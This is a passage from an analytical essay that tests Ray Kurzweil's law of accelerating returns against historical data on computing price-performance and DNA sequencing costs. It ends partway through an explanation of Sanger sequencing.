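# Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns: the doubling of computing power, gene sequencing and brain imaging resolution

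## What Kurzweil claims, and the ideas needed to test it

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer, claims that evolutionary processes, including technology, improve exponentially because each stage supplies better tools for the next. He calls this the law of accelerating returns and thinks it is easiest to measure in information technologies. He relies heavily on three measurements: how much computing a dollar buys, how much it costs to read DNA, and how fine a detail a brain scanner can detect. He concludes from such trends that machines will match human intelligence by 2029, and that by 2045 technological change will be fast enough to break the continuity of human history, an event he calls the Singularity.

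Kurzweil came to forecasting through his own inventions. His teams built an early machine that reads print aloud, the first software to recognise characters in any typeface, and a synthesizer that could imitate a grand piano, according to the biographical note to his Scientific American article *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008). In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he recounts deciding in the 1970s that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, not because the engineers can't get them to work. He therefore began to model how quickly processors, memory and communications were improving, so that he could design products around the components that would exist at launch.

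Kurzweil developed the models into a theory over the following two decades. In his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, written in the late 1980s, he predicted that machine intelligence would become indistinguishable from human intelligence before 2050. During the 1990s he collected data on information technologies, and in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he presented the law and the 2029 date. His essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) restated the law as a list of propositions and added a mathematical model. *The Singularity Is Near* is the fullest version, with charts for dozens of technologies. In an interview just before its sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, came out in 2024, he kept both the 2029 and 2045 dates (Science Friday, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, 2024).

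The idea of a technological singularity predates Kurzweil, and he gives its history in his 2005 book. In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity". In 1965, I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the term "singularity" in the 1980s and 1990s. Kurzweil added measured trends and used them to predict dates. His book is still part of current debate. When the economist John Quiggin republished his own 2005 review of it as *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), he remarked that the book had previewed nearly all of the claims people now make about AI and economic growth.

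### Exponential growth and the logarithmic chart

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in every period, and exponentially if it is multiplied by the same factor in every period. The doubling time is the period over which that factor is two. If a quantity starts at Q₀ and has a doubling time T, then after a time t it stands at

Q(t) = Q₀ × 2^(t/T)

For a falling cost, the doubling time is the time the cost takes to halve. Suppose $1,000 buys one unit of computing today. The table shows how much the same sum buys later under two doubling times.

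| Years from now | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |

Halving the doubling time from twenty-four months to twelve raises the gain over twenty years from about a thousandfold to about a millionfold. Much of Kurzweil's argument therefore depends on whether a trend doubles every twelve, eighteen or twenty-four months.

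The early stages of exponential growth are hard to see on an ordinary chart. When the yearly doubling in the table is plotted on one, the value after thirteen years (8,192) is less than 1 per cent of the full height, and nearly all the visible rise comes in the last seven years. Kurzweil illustrates this with a parable about a lake owner who sees lily pads on less than 1 per cent of the water, leaves for a few weeks, and returns after seven more doublings to find the whole surface covered.

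On the vertical axis of a logarithmic chart, each gridline stands for ten times the one below it, so a tenfold gain covers the same distance wherever it begins. Exponential growth therefore plots as a straight line, and the steepness of the line gives the doubling time. A quantity that doubles every year climbs one gridline every 3.3 years, and one that doubles every two years climbs one every 6.6. If the line bends upward, the doubling time is shrinking, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. If it flattens out, it may be the upper part of an S-curve, which describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a ceiling.

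Kurzweil thinks that most forecasters go wrong by assuming the pace of the last few years will continue, a habit he calls the "intuitive linear" view. His favourite example is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all of human DNA. In 1990, he writes, sceptical biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome and expected the rest to take a century or longer. But if annual output doubled every year from that start, the whole genome would be transcribed in the fourteenth year, within the project's fifteen-year schedule.

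### Moore's law and price-performance

The best-known exponential trend in technology is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noted in the mid-1960s that engineers were doubling the density of transistors on a chip every twelve months. In the mid-1970s he revised the figure to about twenty-four months, which is the version people usually cite.

Kurzweil treats Moore's law as part of a longer trend. He prefers to measure price-performance, meaning how much of a technology's output a fixed sum buys. For computing, his unit is calculations per second (cps) per $1,000, corrected for inflation. His main reason, given in 2001, is that a transistor count leaves out most of the ways computers improve. Smaller transistors also switch faster, because electrons travel a shorter distance. By his reckoning, a chip with twice the transistors, each running twice as fast, does four times the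 work, so a two-year doubling of transistors becomes a one-year doubling of computing power. Design improvements add to this, such as working on several instructions at once or keeping data that the processor will soon need close at hand.

Price-performance also allows comparisons between machines built on different technologies. A mechanical tabulator has no transistors, but it has a calculating speed and a price. Kurzweil could therefore put 49 machines on one chart, from the equipment of the 1890 United States census to the personal computers of the late 1990s. Most of that period came before the first integrated circuit.

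### Three yearly doublings, and a slower one

The first trend in the 2005 book is the price-performance of computing, which Kurzweil says doubles about once a year. He says doubling took three years at the start of the twentieth century and two years in the middle, so his line on the logarithmic chart bends upward.

For DNA, Kurzweil tracks the cost of sequencing, which means reading the order of the chemical "letters", or base pairs, in a DNA molecule. By his figures, the cost fell from about ten dollars per base pair in 1990 to a couple of cents in 2004. In the Scientific American article, he said the ability to sequence DNA was doubling every year.

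Kurzweil claims in the book that the resolution of non-invasive brain scanners, which work from outside the skull, doubles about every twelve months "per unit volume". A scanner divides the brain into small blocks, called voxels, and can't distinguish details within a voxel. If the number of voxels in a given volume doubles, each voxel has half its former volume, but its edge is only about a fifth shorter. Halving the edge takes three doublings, or three years at the claimed rate. The book's chart of the trend, *Resolution of Noninvasive Brain Scanning*, has millimetres on its vertical axis, so a reader has to convert lengths to volumes before comparing it with the claim.

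Kurzweil makes a separate claim that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every *decade*. He calls this the paradigm-shift rate, where a paradigm is one technical approach to a task, such as vacuum tubes or integrated circuits for computing. He supports the claim with two kinds of evidence other than price series. The first is how long inventions took to spread. By the figures Kurzweil (2006) used, the telephone took about half a century to reach a quarter of the American population, and the World Wide Web took about seven years. The second is a set of timelines of major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, in which the gaps between events keep shrinking.

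Kurzweil's much-repeated statement that the twenty-first century will see some 20,000 years of progress follows from his claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade. A count by decades reproduces the figure. With the rate in the year 2000 as the standard, the 1990s count as ten years of progress, the 1980s as five, the 1970s as two and a half, and the whole twentieth century as about twenty. The 2000s then count as twenty years, the 2010s as forty and the 2090s as 10,240, for a total of 20,460 over the twenty-first century.

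Over ten years, a quantity that doubles yearly grows about a thousandfold, while the paradigm-shift rate only doubles. The two claims also need different tests. Anyone with a price list can check the cost of a calculation, but measuring the paradigm-shift rate requires judging which events count as major.

### The argument in six premises

Kurzweil's argument from these trends to a date for human-level AI can be divided into six premises. One describes past measurements, three explain those measurements, and the last two extend the trends into the future.

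1. The three measures have grown exponentially. Computing per dollar, the cost of sequencing and the resolution of brain scans have each followed a roughly straight line on a logarithmic chart, or in the case of computing one that bends upward. The records differ a good deal in length, since the one for computing starts with the 1890 census and the one for sequencing costs in 1990. Kurzweil offers similar charts for computer memory, communication speeds and the size of the internet, as evidence that the pattern belongs to information technology in general.

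2. When one paradigm nears its limit, another takes over. Kurzweil accepts that no single technique improves exponentially for ever, and that each follows an S-curve. But as a technique matures, Kurzweil (2004) argues in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, pressure builds for a replacement and research money flows to it, and by then the successor usually has a niche of its own. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum. By that point, around 1960, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios. Kurzweil counts five paradigms in computing so far: electromechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected the shrinking of flat chips to end by about 2020 and three-dimensional circuits to come next. On this view the long exponential trend consists of a cascade of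 S-curves.

3. Progress feeds itself, because better tools build the next tools. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. Their successors design chips on computers that contain the previous generation of chips. Kurzweil regards this as the same feedback that speeds up biological evolution, where DNA, once it had evolved, gave later evolution a way to record its results. He adds a second loop that runs through money. As computing gets cheaper people buy more of it, and the industry can spend more on research: a handful of projects in the 1940s had become a business with over a trillion dollars in yearly revenue by 2005. The second loop is his explanation for the shrinking doubling time.

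4. The trends therefore do not hang on particular people or decisions. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009) he said that his computing chart bears no mark of the Great Depression, either world war or the Cold War, and he called the progression "inexorable". He doesn't deny that people do the work. Every point on the curves, he wrote in 2001, represents "an intense human drama of innovation and competition". His analogy, which Kurzweil spelled out in 2006, is with a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, yet the temperature and pressure of the whole obey precise laws, and in the same way a great many unpredictable projects can add up to a predictable trend.

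5. The trends can be extended decades ahead. Kurzweil distinguishes between forecasts about particular projects, which he thinks are hard, and forecasts about the measures themselves. Asked in 2006 for the cost of computing in 2010, of sequencing a base pair in 2012, or for the resolution of brain scans in 2014, he could give a figure, he said, and it was "likely to be correct". He applies the same method over much longer spans, and in the 2001 essay he projects computing per dollar as far as 2059. He does expect physics to set a limit in the end on how much computation matter and energy can support, but not one that will slow the trend in the next few decades.

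6. Enough computing power and detailed enough brain scans yield human-level AI by 2029. Kurzweil treats hardware as necessary but not sufficient. On the hardware side he estimates how many calculations per second the brain performs, roughly 10¹⁶ in the Computer History Museum interview, and reads off the chart when $1,000 will buy that much, which he put at about 2019. The software is to come largely from the brain itself. Sharper scans let researchers work out how each region processes information, they turn what they learn into working models, and by the mid-2020s the models cover human intelligence as a whole. A few years later, at the end of the 2020s, a computer passes the Turing test, in which a judge conversing in text tries to tell a machine from a person. From there the feedback in premise 3 no longer has to wait for human engineers, because the machines can redesign themselves,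 and Kurzweil expects this to lead on to the Singularity.

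## Computing power per dollar

The first premise has the most evidence in computing, and much of that evidence supports Kurzweil. The cost of a calculation has fallen exponentially since the Second World War, and between about 1985 and 2006 it halved roughly once a year. Kurzweil also makes the stronger claim that the doubling time for computing power per dollar keeps shrinking, but measurements since 2006 go against it. Computing power per dollar has doubled about every two years in the graphics processors and AI chips that now do most of the arithmetic for AI. As a result, $1,000 buys a few hundred times less computing today than his curve implies.

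### The chart of 49 machines

The 49 machines on Kurzweil's chart include the vacuum-tube computer that predicted Eisenhower's election for CBS and the personal computer he used to dictate his 2001 essay. Kurzweil concluded from the upward bend in the points that computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

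He also fitted a formula to the twentieth-century points:

cps per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The expression after "10^" is the exponent, which is the curve's height on the logarithmic chart in powers of ten. In ordinary exponential growth, the exponent would rise by the same amount every year. Here it includes 3.4 raised to the number of centuries since 1900, a term that itself grows exponentially. In 1900 this term is 1 and the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, so on the curve $1,000 bought a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second, or a little under one a day. In 2000 the term is 3.4 and the exponent is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, so $1,000 bought 2.5 billion calculations per second.

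The steepness of the curve at any date gives the doubling time. This is 4.1 years divided by the same growing term, so it halves about every 57 years.

| Year | cps per $1,000 on the curve | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.9 |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 0.9 |

The formula agrees well with Kurzweil's description of the earlier periods, giving average doubling times of 2.8 years for 1910–1950 and 2.0 years for 1950–1966. For the 1990s, however, it gives 1.3 years, and it doesn't reach yearly doubling until about 2015, so "every year" overstated the rate in 2001. Over a decade, doubling every 1.3 years yields just over two hundredfold growth, compared with a thousandfold for yearly doubling.

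For the part of his curve after 2000, Kurzweil counts the calculations of a neural network, which multiplies each signal by the strength of a connection and adds up the results. He thought these were at least a hundred times cheaper than the calculations of an ordinary processor such as the Pentium III, a saving he equated with about six years of progress. The projection therefore switches to an easier unit just where the historical data stop. Neural networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic, so the fairest match for his unit today is an AI chip working at low precision.

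### What $1,000 buys now

The precision of a calculation depends on how many binary digits, or bits, the machine uses for each number. A 32-bit number is precise to about seven decimal digits. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit arithmetic to compare old and new graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at the same time. It adds that newer GPUs often support faster but less precise formats.

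*Chip performance per dollar*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, puts the formats on one scale by multiplying each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10¹² of these bit-operations per second. At 8 bits per operation, $1,000 therefore bought about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

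The table also corrects for inflation. American consumer prices have slightly less than doubled since 2000, when the projected part of Kurzweil's curve begins, so the table uses $2,000 of chips for every $1,000 on the curve, which slightly favours Kurzweil. It compares the result with the curve's value for 2026.

| Precision | Operations per second for $2,000 | Curve's value divided by this |
|---|---|---|
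| 16-bit | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | about 630 |
| 8-bit | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | about 315 |
| 4-bit | 7.0 × 10¹⁴ | about 160 |

Most of the approximations in the table also favour the curve. Epoch uses the peak speeds on chip makers' specification sheets, which real programs seldom reach, and its prices cover the processor module but not the server. A chip may reach its rated speed in only one number format. Chip makers also usually count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, while the pair arguably counts as one in Kurzweil's unit.

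Some chips do better than the average. Google's TPU v6e, an AI chip designed for its own data centres, offers 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. Epoch bases this figure on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, because Google did not sell the chip directly. An outside buyer would probably have paid more. Even at the price Epoch uses, $2,000 of TPUs working at 8 bits would fall short of the curve by a factor of about 120.

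The shortfall, a factor of 315, equals 8.3 doublings. The curve required about 25 doublings between 2000 and 2026. If its value for 2000 was right, the computing power that $1,000 buys at 8-bit precision doubled about 17 times, or once every eighteen months, and so grew more than a hundred thousandfold.

Kurzweil's curve passed today's 8-bit level in 2018, so by that measure the hardware is seven or eight years behind. The hardware will take longer than that to reach the levels the curve gives for 2023 and 2026, unless chips start to improve at the curve's pace. Epoch estimates the current doubling time at 1.7 years, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

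| Doubling time from now on | Years until $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ cps (2023 on the curve) | Years until it buys 1.1 × 10¹⁷ cps (2026 on the curve) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 years | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| 1.4 years | 6.8 | 11.6 |
| 1.7 years | 8.2 | 14.1 |
| 2.3 years | 11.1 | 19.1 |

Kurzweil defends his dates by saying that even an error of several orders of magnitude in an estimate such as the brain's computing capacity shifts them by relatively few years. That is true when doublings come quickly. A tenfold error shifts the dates by 3.3 years if computing per dollar doubles every year, and by 5.6 years at Epoch's current rate. Every other uncertainty in the forecast therefore matters more when the trend is slower.

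Kurzweil's favourite comparison also points to a doubling time longer than a year. In 2005, he compared the IBM 7094 he had used at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1967 with a notebook computer he used in 2004. The notebook carried out about eight million times as many instructions per dollar. He counted this as 24 doublings in 37 years, or one every 18.5 months, though eight million is closer to 23 doublings. He argued that counting the notebook's larger memory, better software and faster communications would shorten the doubling time, but didn't calculate by how much.

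In the Computer History Museum interview four years later, he compared the same machine with a mobile phone and estimated a billionfold gain since his student days. That is about 30 doublings in some 42 years, or one every 17 months. He then predicted another billionfold gain in the next 25 years, which would require a doubling every ten months. At Epoch's current rate, the gain over 25 years would be about 21,000-fold.

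### A longer record with more machines

Kurzweil cited a similar chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec as support for the upward bend. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec used past trends to forecast that cheap machines would have enough processing power and memory to match the human brain in the 2020s. But the two charts include some of the same computers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

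The Yale economist William Nordhaus provided a more independent check in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He collected prices and performance figures for 253 devices, about five times as many as Kurzweil, and started the record with people doing sums by hand. His unit of computing power is roughly the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in eighty. For the early machines, he measured performance mainly by how long they took to add. For computers from the 1940s to the 1970s, he used a formula that also covers features such as memory, and for later ones he used the results of standard sets of test programs. He calculated cost by spreading each machine's price over its working life and adding the expense of running it.

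By this measure, the cost of computing fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, with nearly all of the fall in the last sixty years of that period. Nordhaus tested for a break in the trend and found that 1944 fitted best, although the years on either side fitted almost as well.

The table gives his estimates by period. He states them as continuous rates, so the halving time in years is 0.69 divided by the rate.

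| Period | Yearly fall in the cost of computing (continuous rate) | Halving time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | more than 100 |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 |

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that computing power per dollar was then doubling every year, and in Nordhaus's data it was, or very nearly. Nordhaus also found that between 1982 and 2001 computing power improved 18 per cent a year faster than Moore's law alone would imply, which supports Kurzweil's choice of price-performance over transistor counts.

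The choice of test programs affects the result somewhat. Nordhaus compared his series with WorldBench, a set of tests for personal computers published by the magazine PC World. Between 1992 and 2002, WorldBench performance per dollar doubled about every 1.3 years, against 1.1 years for the machines in his own data. He thinks any long-run bias probably understates progress, because a test can only include tasks that the computers of its day can perform.

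Nordhaus and Kurzweil disagree about the shape of the curve. If Kurzweil's double exponential is right, the doubling time should shrink steadily. In Nordhaus's series, progress was close to nil for decades, jumped during the Second World War, slowed over the following forty years and then sped up sharply. He could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s.

The disagreement is widest before 1945. A doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 would mean a gain of about ten-thousandfold. Nordhaus found that the typical cost of a million units of computing power fell from $146 in the late nineteenth century to $92 in 1900–1939, in 2006 dollars. He warns that the early estimates are subject to large errors, but the most likely explanation for the gap is that Kurzweil's period ends in 1950 and so includes the first electronic computers. A smooth line from the tabulators of 1910 to the vacuum-tube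 machines of 1950 spreads a sudden wartime jump over forty years.

The upward bend is real in the sense that computing improved much faster after 1985 than before 1940. Some researchers call such growth superexponential, and *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* raises the question of whether it can last. Nordhaus's numbers give a reason to doubt it, because they show two periods of rapid improvement separated by a slowdown, which doesn't establish a law that the doubling time must keep shrinking.

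### Tuomi's objections to the data

The Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi made the more basic criticism that the usual charts of computing progress may not measure anything consistent. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), he compared several popular versions of Moore's law with the record and concluded that none had held. He mainly criticized the version that had become standard by the 1990s, a doubling every eighteen months. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971. At that rate of doubling, a chip in 2000 would have had about 1.4 billion more transistors than Intel's Pentium 4 did.

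When Tuomi plotted all of Intel's processors instead of a selection, he found that the growth in transistor counts varied widely. The number of transistors doubled about every 22 months during the first decade, about every 33 months after the launch of the 80386 family in the mid-1980s, and about every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. The count then rose sharply around 2000, largely because Intel began putting more memory on the same piece of silicon as the processor. In 1998, one model in the Celeron line had 7.5 million transistors, and its successor a few months later had 19 million.

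These figures count against the eighteen-month version of the law, but much less against Moore's own revised forecast of a doubling every two years. Transistor counts rose from 2,250 in 1971 to 42 million in the Pentium 4, which is about fourteen doublings in 29 years, or one every two years. Tuomi's data show that growth was irregular between those two points.

Tuomi also pointed out that a chart's trend depends heavily on the date assigned to each product. The 16-kilobit memory chip was available in 1976, but manufacturers didn't ship it in the largest numbers until about 1983, so a chart could reasonably use either year. He observed that it is easy to get a straight line on a logarithmic chart if one can move the points sideways, and he thought this freedom helped explain why people kept believing in versions of the law that their own data contradicted. The caption of one published chart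 he discusses implied a doubling every 18 months, but the plotted points showed one about every 26 months.

Computing power is even harder to measure. The processor in the original IBM personal computer needed about twelve clock cycles for an average instruction, while processors by 2002 could complete three or more instructions per cycle. Instructions also differ in how much work they do, since one may handle a single bit and another a thousand. Computer makers learned to tune their software to the standard test programs meant to solve this problem, and the organisation behind one widely used set had to revise it.

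Kurzweil had partly answered this the year before, when he argued for measuring price-performance. If computers also improve through faster circuits and better design, an irregular transistor count is weak evidence of the overall trend. In 2005 he gave separate figures for different levels of the technology. Transistors per Intel processor doubled every two years, instructions per second per processor doubled every 1.8 years, and the cost of one transistor performing one switching cycle halved every 1.1 years.

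But the reply doesn't resolve the problem of measurement, because a computer's speed is part of its price-performance. Tuomi found that the instruction rates of Intel's chips took more than three years to double in the decade after 1971 and about as long in the following decade, whereas Kurzweil's figure is 1.8 years. The choice of products probably explains part of the gap. Intel sold at least ten versions of the 80386, some built for speed and others for low cost or low power consumption, and Tuomi counted them all.

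The chart of 49 machines has the same difficulty and covers a far wider range of devices. According to Nordhaus, the tabulator that Herman Hollerith built for the 1890 census could count and do simple addition but could not subtract, multiply or divide. In a government test, it processed about one punched card every two seconds. Converting that rate to calculations per second, on a scale that also includes the Pentium, is partly a matter of convention.

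Such errors have little effect on the long-run average. Kurzweil's curve goes through about 48 doublings between 1900 and 2000. If the figure for the first machine were wrong by a factor of ten, the average doubling time for the century would change from 2.1 years to between 2.0 and 2.3. Errors affect the bend in the curve more, because it depends on the slope over shorter periods. A tenfold error at either end of the period from 1950 to 1966 would turn a two-year doubling time into one of about 1.4 or 3.4 years. The chart is therefore good evidence that computing improved exponentially over the century, but much weaker evidence that the doubling time shrank smoothly.

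### Graphics processors and AI chips

Measurements for the years after Nordhaus's data end come mostly from GPUs. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* measured floating-point operations per second per dollar, where a floating-point operation is a sum or product of numbers with a movable decimal point. This figure doubled every 2.46 years across all the GPUs in the data, and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. Epoch notes that these rates are considerably faster than earlier studies of GPU prices generally found. They are about half the rate Kurzweil claimed.

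Chip speed, leaving price aside, shows a similar trend. Rahman reports in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that 16-bit performance rose by 36 per cent a year. Less precise number formats and circuits specialised for neural networks brought further gains.

Supporters of Kurzweil's chart have continued to extend it. The blog post *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), which includes a version updated to 2016 with Kurzweil's permission, still describes computing per dollar as doubling every year over the previous thirty years. Nordhaus's data support that rate for the first twenty of those years, but the GPU series point to a doubling time of at least two years for the last ten.

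These slow GPU figures and the eighteen-month average for 2000–2026 calculated above can both be right. The average compares the ordinary processors of 2000 with AI chips at 8-bit precision, so it includes the gains from switching to a different type of chip and from using fewer bits. A series that follows GPUs at a fixed precision leaves out both gains. Going from 32 bits to 8 accounts for about two doublings, but designers can halve the number of bits only a few more times.

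Epoch's newest series counts bit-operations, so chips don't score higher just for using lower precision. It also weights each chip by how much customers spend on it, which makes it a better guide to what buyers get than a list of the best products. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, performance per dollar rose by 49 per cent a year, after inflation. The estimate is based on twelve quarters and 24 types of chip.

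Growth over those three years was very uneven. Until mid-2024, price-performance rose at only 6 per cent a year, a rate at which doubling would take about twelve years. It then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell generation. The later growth roughly matches Kurzweil's yearly doubling, but measuring only the earlier part of the period would have suggested that the trend had stopped.

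A comparison over a longer period suggests that a doubling time of 1.7 years is about right. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars as its P100 did at launch in 2016, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That makes it 37 times more cost-effective, which is a little over five doublings in about nine years.

The comparison also shows that chips are becoming more expensive, though their performance has so far risen faster than their price. Performance per dollar can also change without any change in the technology, improving when a supplier faces more competition and worsening when customers have few alternatives. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered nearly six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's older H100, but much of that difference reflects Nvidia's profit margin and Epoch's pricing of Google's chips near cost.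 Nvidia's H20, designed for China to comply with American export rules, offered about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100.

For the same reason, a shortage could have a large effect. If the price of AI chips rose by half in a year and nothing else changed, the increase would cancel about a year of progress at the recent rate. Epoch ends its series with the fourth quarter of 2025 because its sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete, so the series does not yet show whether prices in 2026 have changed the trend. A single year would be weak evidence either way, because the series was flat for a stretch before it jumped in 2024.

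### Cheaper chips and more spending

The computation used to train AI models has grown much faster than the computation a dollar buys. Training computation is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and the length of the training run. A developer can increase it tenfold by renting ten times as many chips, with no improvement in price-performance. Rapid growth in training computation is therefore poor evidence for Kurzweil's claim about how much computing $1,000 buys.

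Epoch AI's sales data separate growth in spending from growth in performance per dollar for the industry as a whole. In the first quarter of 2023, buyers spent about $3.8 billion on the chips in its survey. In the last quarter of 2025, they spent about $60 billion in constant dollars, or sixteen times as much. Over the same period, performance per dollar rose by a factor of about 2.5. The computing power sold per quarter therefore rose fortyfold, doubling about every six months.

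Of the 5.3 doublings, higher spending accounts for four and better price-performance for the other 1.3. Some of the new chips replaced older ones or were not yet running, so the computing power in use may have grown at a different rate. But spending's share is large enough that it probably still explains most of the recent growth.

Kurzweil expects spending to rise and to help speed up the technology. Rising spending can do this only as long as buyers can afford it. Another sixteenfold increase over the following two and three-quarter years would take spending on AI chips to nearly a trillion dollars a quarter. If spending grows more slowly, the growth of total computing power will fall back towards the rate at which the chips improve.

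## The cost of sequencing DNA

The cost of sequencing DNA has fallen faster than the cost of computing since 2001, but far less steadily. Between 2001 and 2022, the cost of reading a human genome halved about every fourteen months on average, close to the yearly halving Kurzweil claims. However, more than half of the halvings came in the four years after October 2007, when the large sequencing centres switched to a new kind of machine. Before the switch, the cost took about nineteen months to halve, and from 2012 to 2022 it took nearly three years.

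### From ten dollars to two cents

By Kurzweil's own figures, the cost of sequencing DNA halved about every 19 months, not every year. It fell from ten dollars per base pair in 1990 to two cents in 2004, a factor of 500, or about nine halvings in fourteen years. Yearly halving would have brought the cost down to 0.06 cents, about a thirtieth of his 2004 figure.

When Kurzweil presented these costs in 2006, he also said that the amount of genetic data collected was doubling every year. The amount of data can double every year even if the cost doesn't halve, as long as laboratories also spend more. Total computing power has likewise grown faster than computing power per dollar because spending on computers has risen.

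The halving time also depends on the starting date. *Data handling strategies for high throughput pyrosequencers* dates the ten-dollar price to 1986, so the fall to two cents took eighteen years, an average of two years per halving.

It also matters what counts as a base. Sequencing machines read DNA in short stretches and make errors, so a centre reads each part of a genome several times and combines the results. The average number of readings is called the coverage. A raw base is one letter in one reading, and a finished base is one letter of the checked, final sequence. *The Human Genome Project* (2003), by Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, who managed the project for its main funders, puts the cost of a finished base in late 2002 at just under nine cents. A raw base cost about 0.3 cents a few months later, according to the accounts of the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI),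 described in Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. The thirtyfold difference equals nearly five halvings, so a chart that starts with finished bases and ends with raw ones would greatly exaggerate the fall in cost.

### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project is Kurzweil's favourite example of critics misled by linear thinking, but his accounts of their estimate vary. In the 2005 book he says they predicted the project would take thousands of years, and in the 2006 talk he says at least a hundred. At one ten-thousandth of the genome per year, sequencing would take 10,000 years, so even the critics in the 2006 version allowed for it to become much faster.

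The project's planners also expected improvement. In 1988 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended a fifteen-year project costing about $200 million a year. As Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain, planners initially assumed a cost of one to two dollars per base, well below the ten dollars Kurzweil gives for 1990. The project's success therefore counts against the critics, but some experts had foreseen the pace of progress it required.

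Sequencing output grew roughly as Kurzweil describes. The table compares the share of the genome the centres had sequenced with the running total if yearly output had doubled each year from his 1990 figure of one ten-thousandth of the genome. A draft sequence has gaps and more errors than a finished one. The March 1999 figures come from California Healthline's *HUMAN GENOME*, and the late 2001 figures come from Maher's *A Flood in Genomics*.

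| Date | Total if output doubled every year | Finished sequence | Finished and draft sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | 6% | 10% | 15% |
| Late 2001 | 38% | 55% | 97% |
| April 2003 | 100% | essentially complete | – |

The finished sequence stayed a little ahead of yearly doubling. The draft sequence grew much faster, from a small part of the genome in March 1999 to most of it in June 2000. Kurzweil leaves out this burst. He said in 2006 that ten years into the project, sceptics could still point out that only 2 per cent was done. But the centres had released their working draft by the ten-year mark. Even on his assumption of yearly doubling, the total after ten years would have been about 10 per cent.

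New machines made the burst possible. In *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing*, Russo reports that Robert Waterston, who directed one of the large centres, listed better sequencers first when he explained the acceleration. The centres began installing them in 1999, and Collins and colleagues recall that the machines performed poorly for the first few months.

In May 1998 the founders of a new company, later named Celera Genomics, announced a rival effort to sequence the genome at a vastly lower cost using the latest machines, according to *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of data sharing in the Human Genome Project. The public project's leaders worried that scientists might have to pay to see the company's sequence. At a meeting in Houston in February 1999, Collins proposed finishing the public draft eighteen months early, in the spring of 2000. The centres would have to raise their output tenfold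 within a few months, although earlier attempts to more than double or triple it in a year had nearly always failed.

NHGRI's budget for its sequencing centres also rose, from about $71 million in 1998 to $130 million in 1999 and a peak of $199 million in 2002.

In the mid-1980s, the best-equipped laboratories read about 1,000 bases a day. By January 2000, the Human Genome Project's twenty centres were together reading 1,000 a second, about 86,000 times as much as one of those laboratories. Output per centre had risen about 4,300-fold, which is twelve doublings in some fifteen years, or one every fifteen months.

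The Human Genome Project finished in April 2003, about two years early, at a cost of $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. Most of this money paid for work other than sequencing the human genome, such as mapping, developing technology and sequencing simpler organisms. NHGRI estimates that the draft human sequence cost about $300 million worldwide and that finishing it cost another $150 million. Comparing the full $2.7 billion with the price of a genome today therefore overstates the fall in cost by a factor of six.

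### How the machines read DNA

The Human Genome Project used a method that the British biochemist Frederick Sanger developed in the 1970s. An enzyme copies the DNA using a supply of the four bases, including a few altered ones that stop the copying wherever the enzyme inserts them. Different copies stop at different points, which produces fragments of every length. An electric field then pulls the fragments through a gel, where shorter ones travel faster. In automated versions, a coloured dye marks the last base of each fragment, and a detector reads the sequence from the order of the colours.

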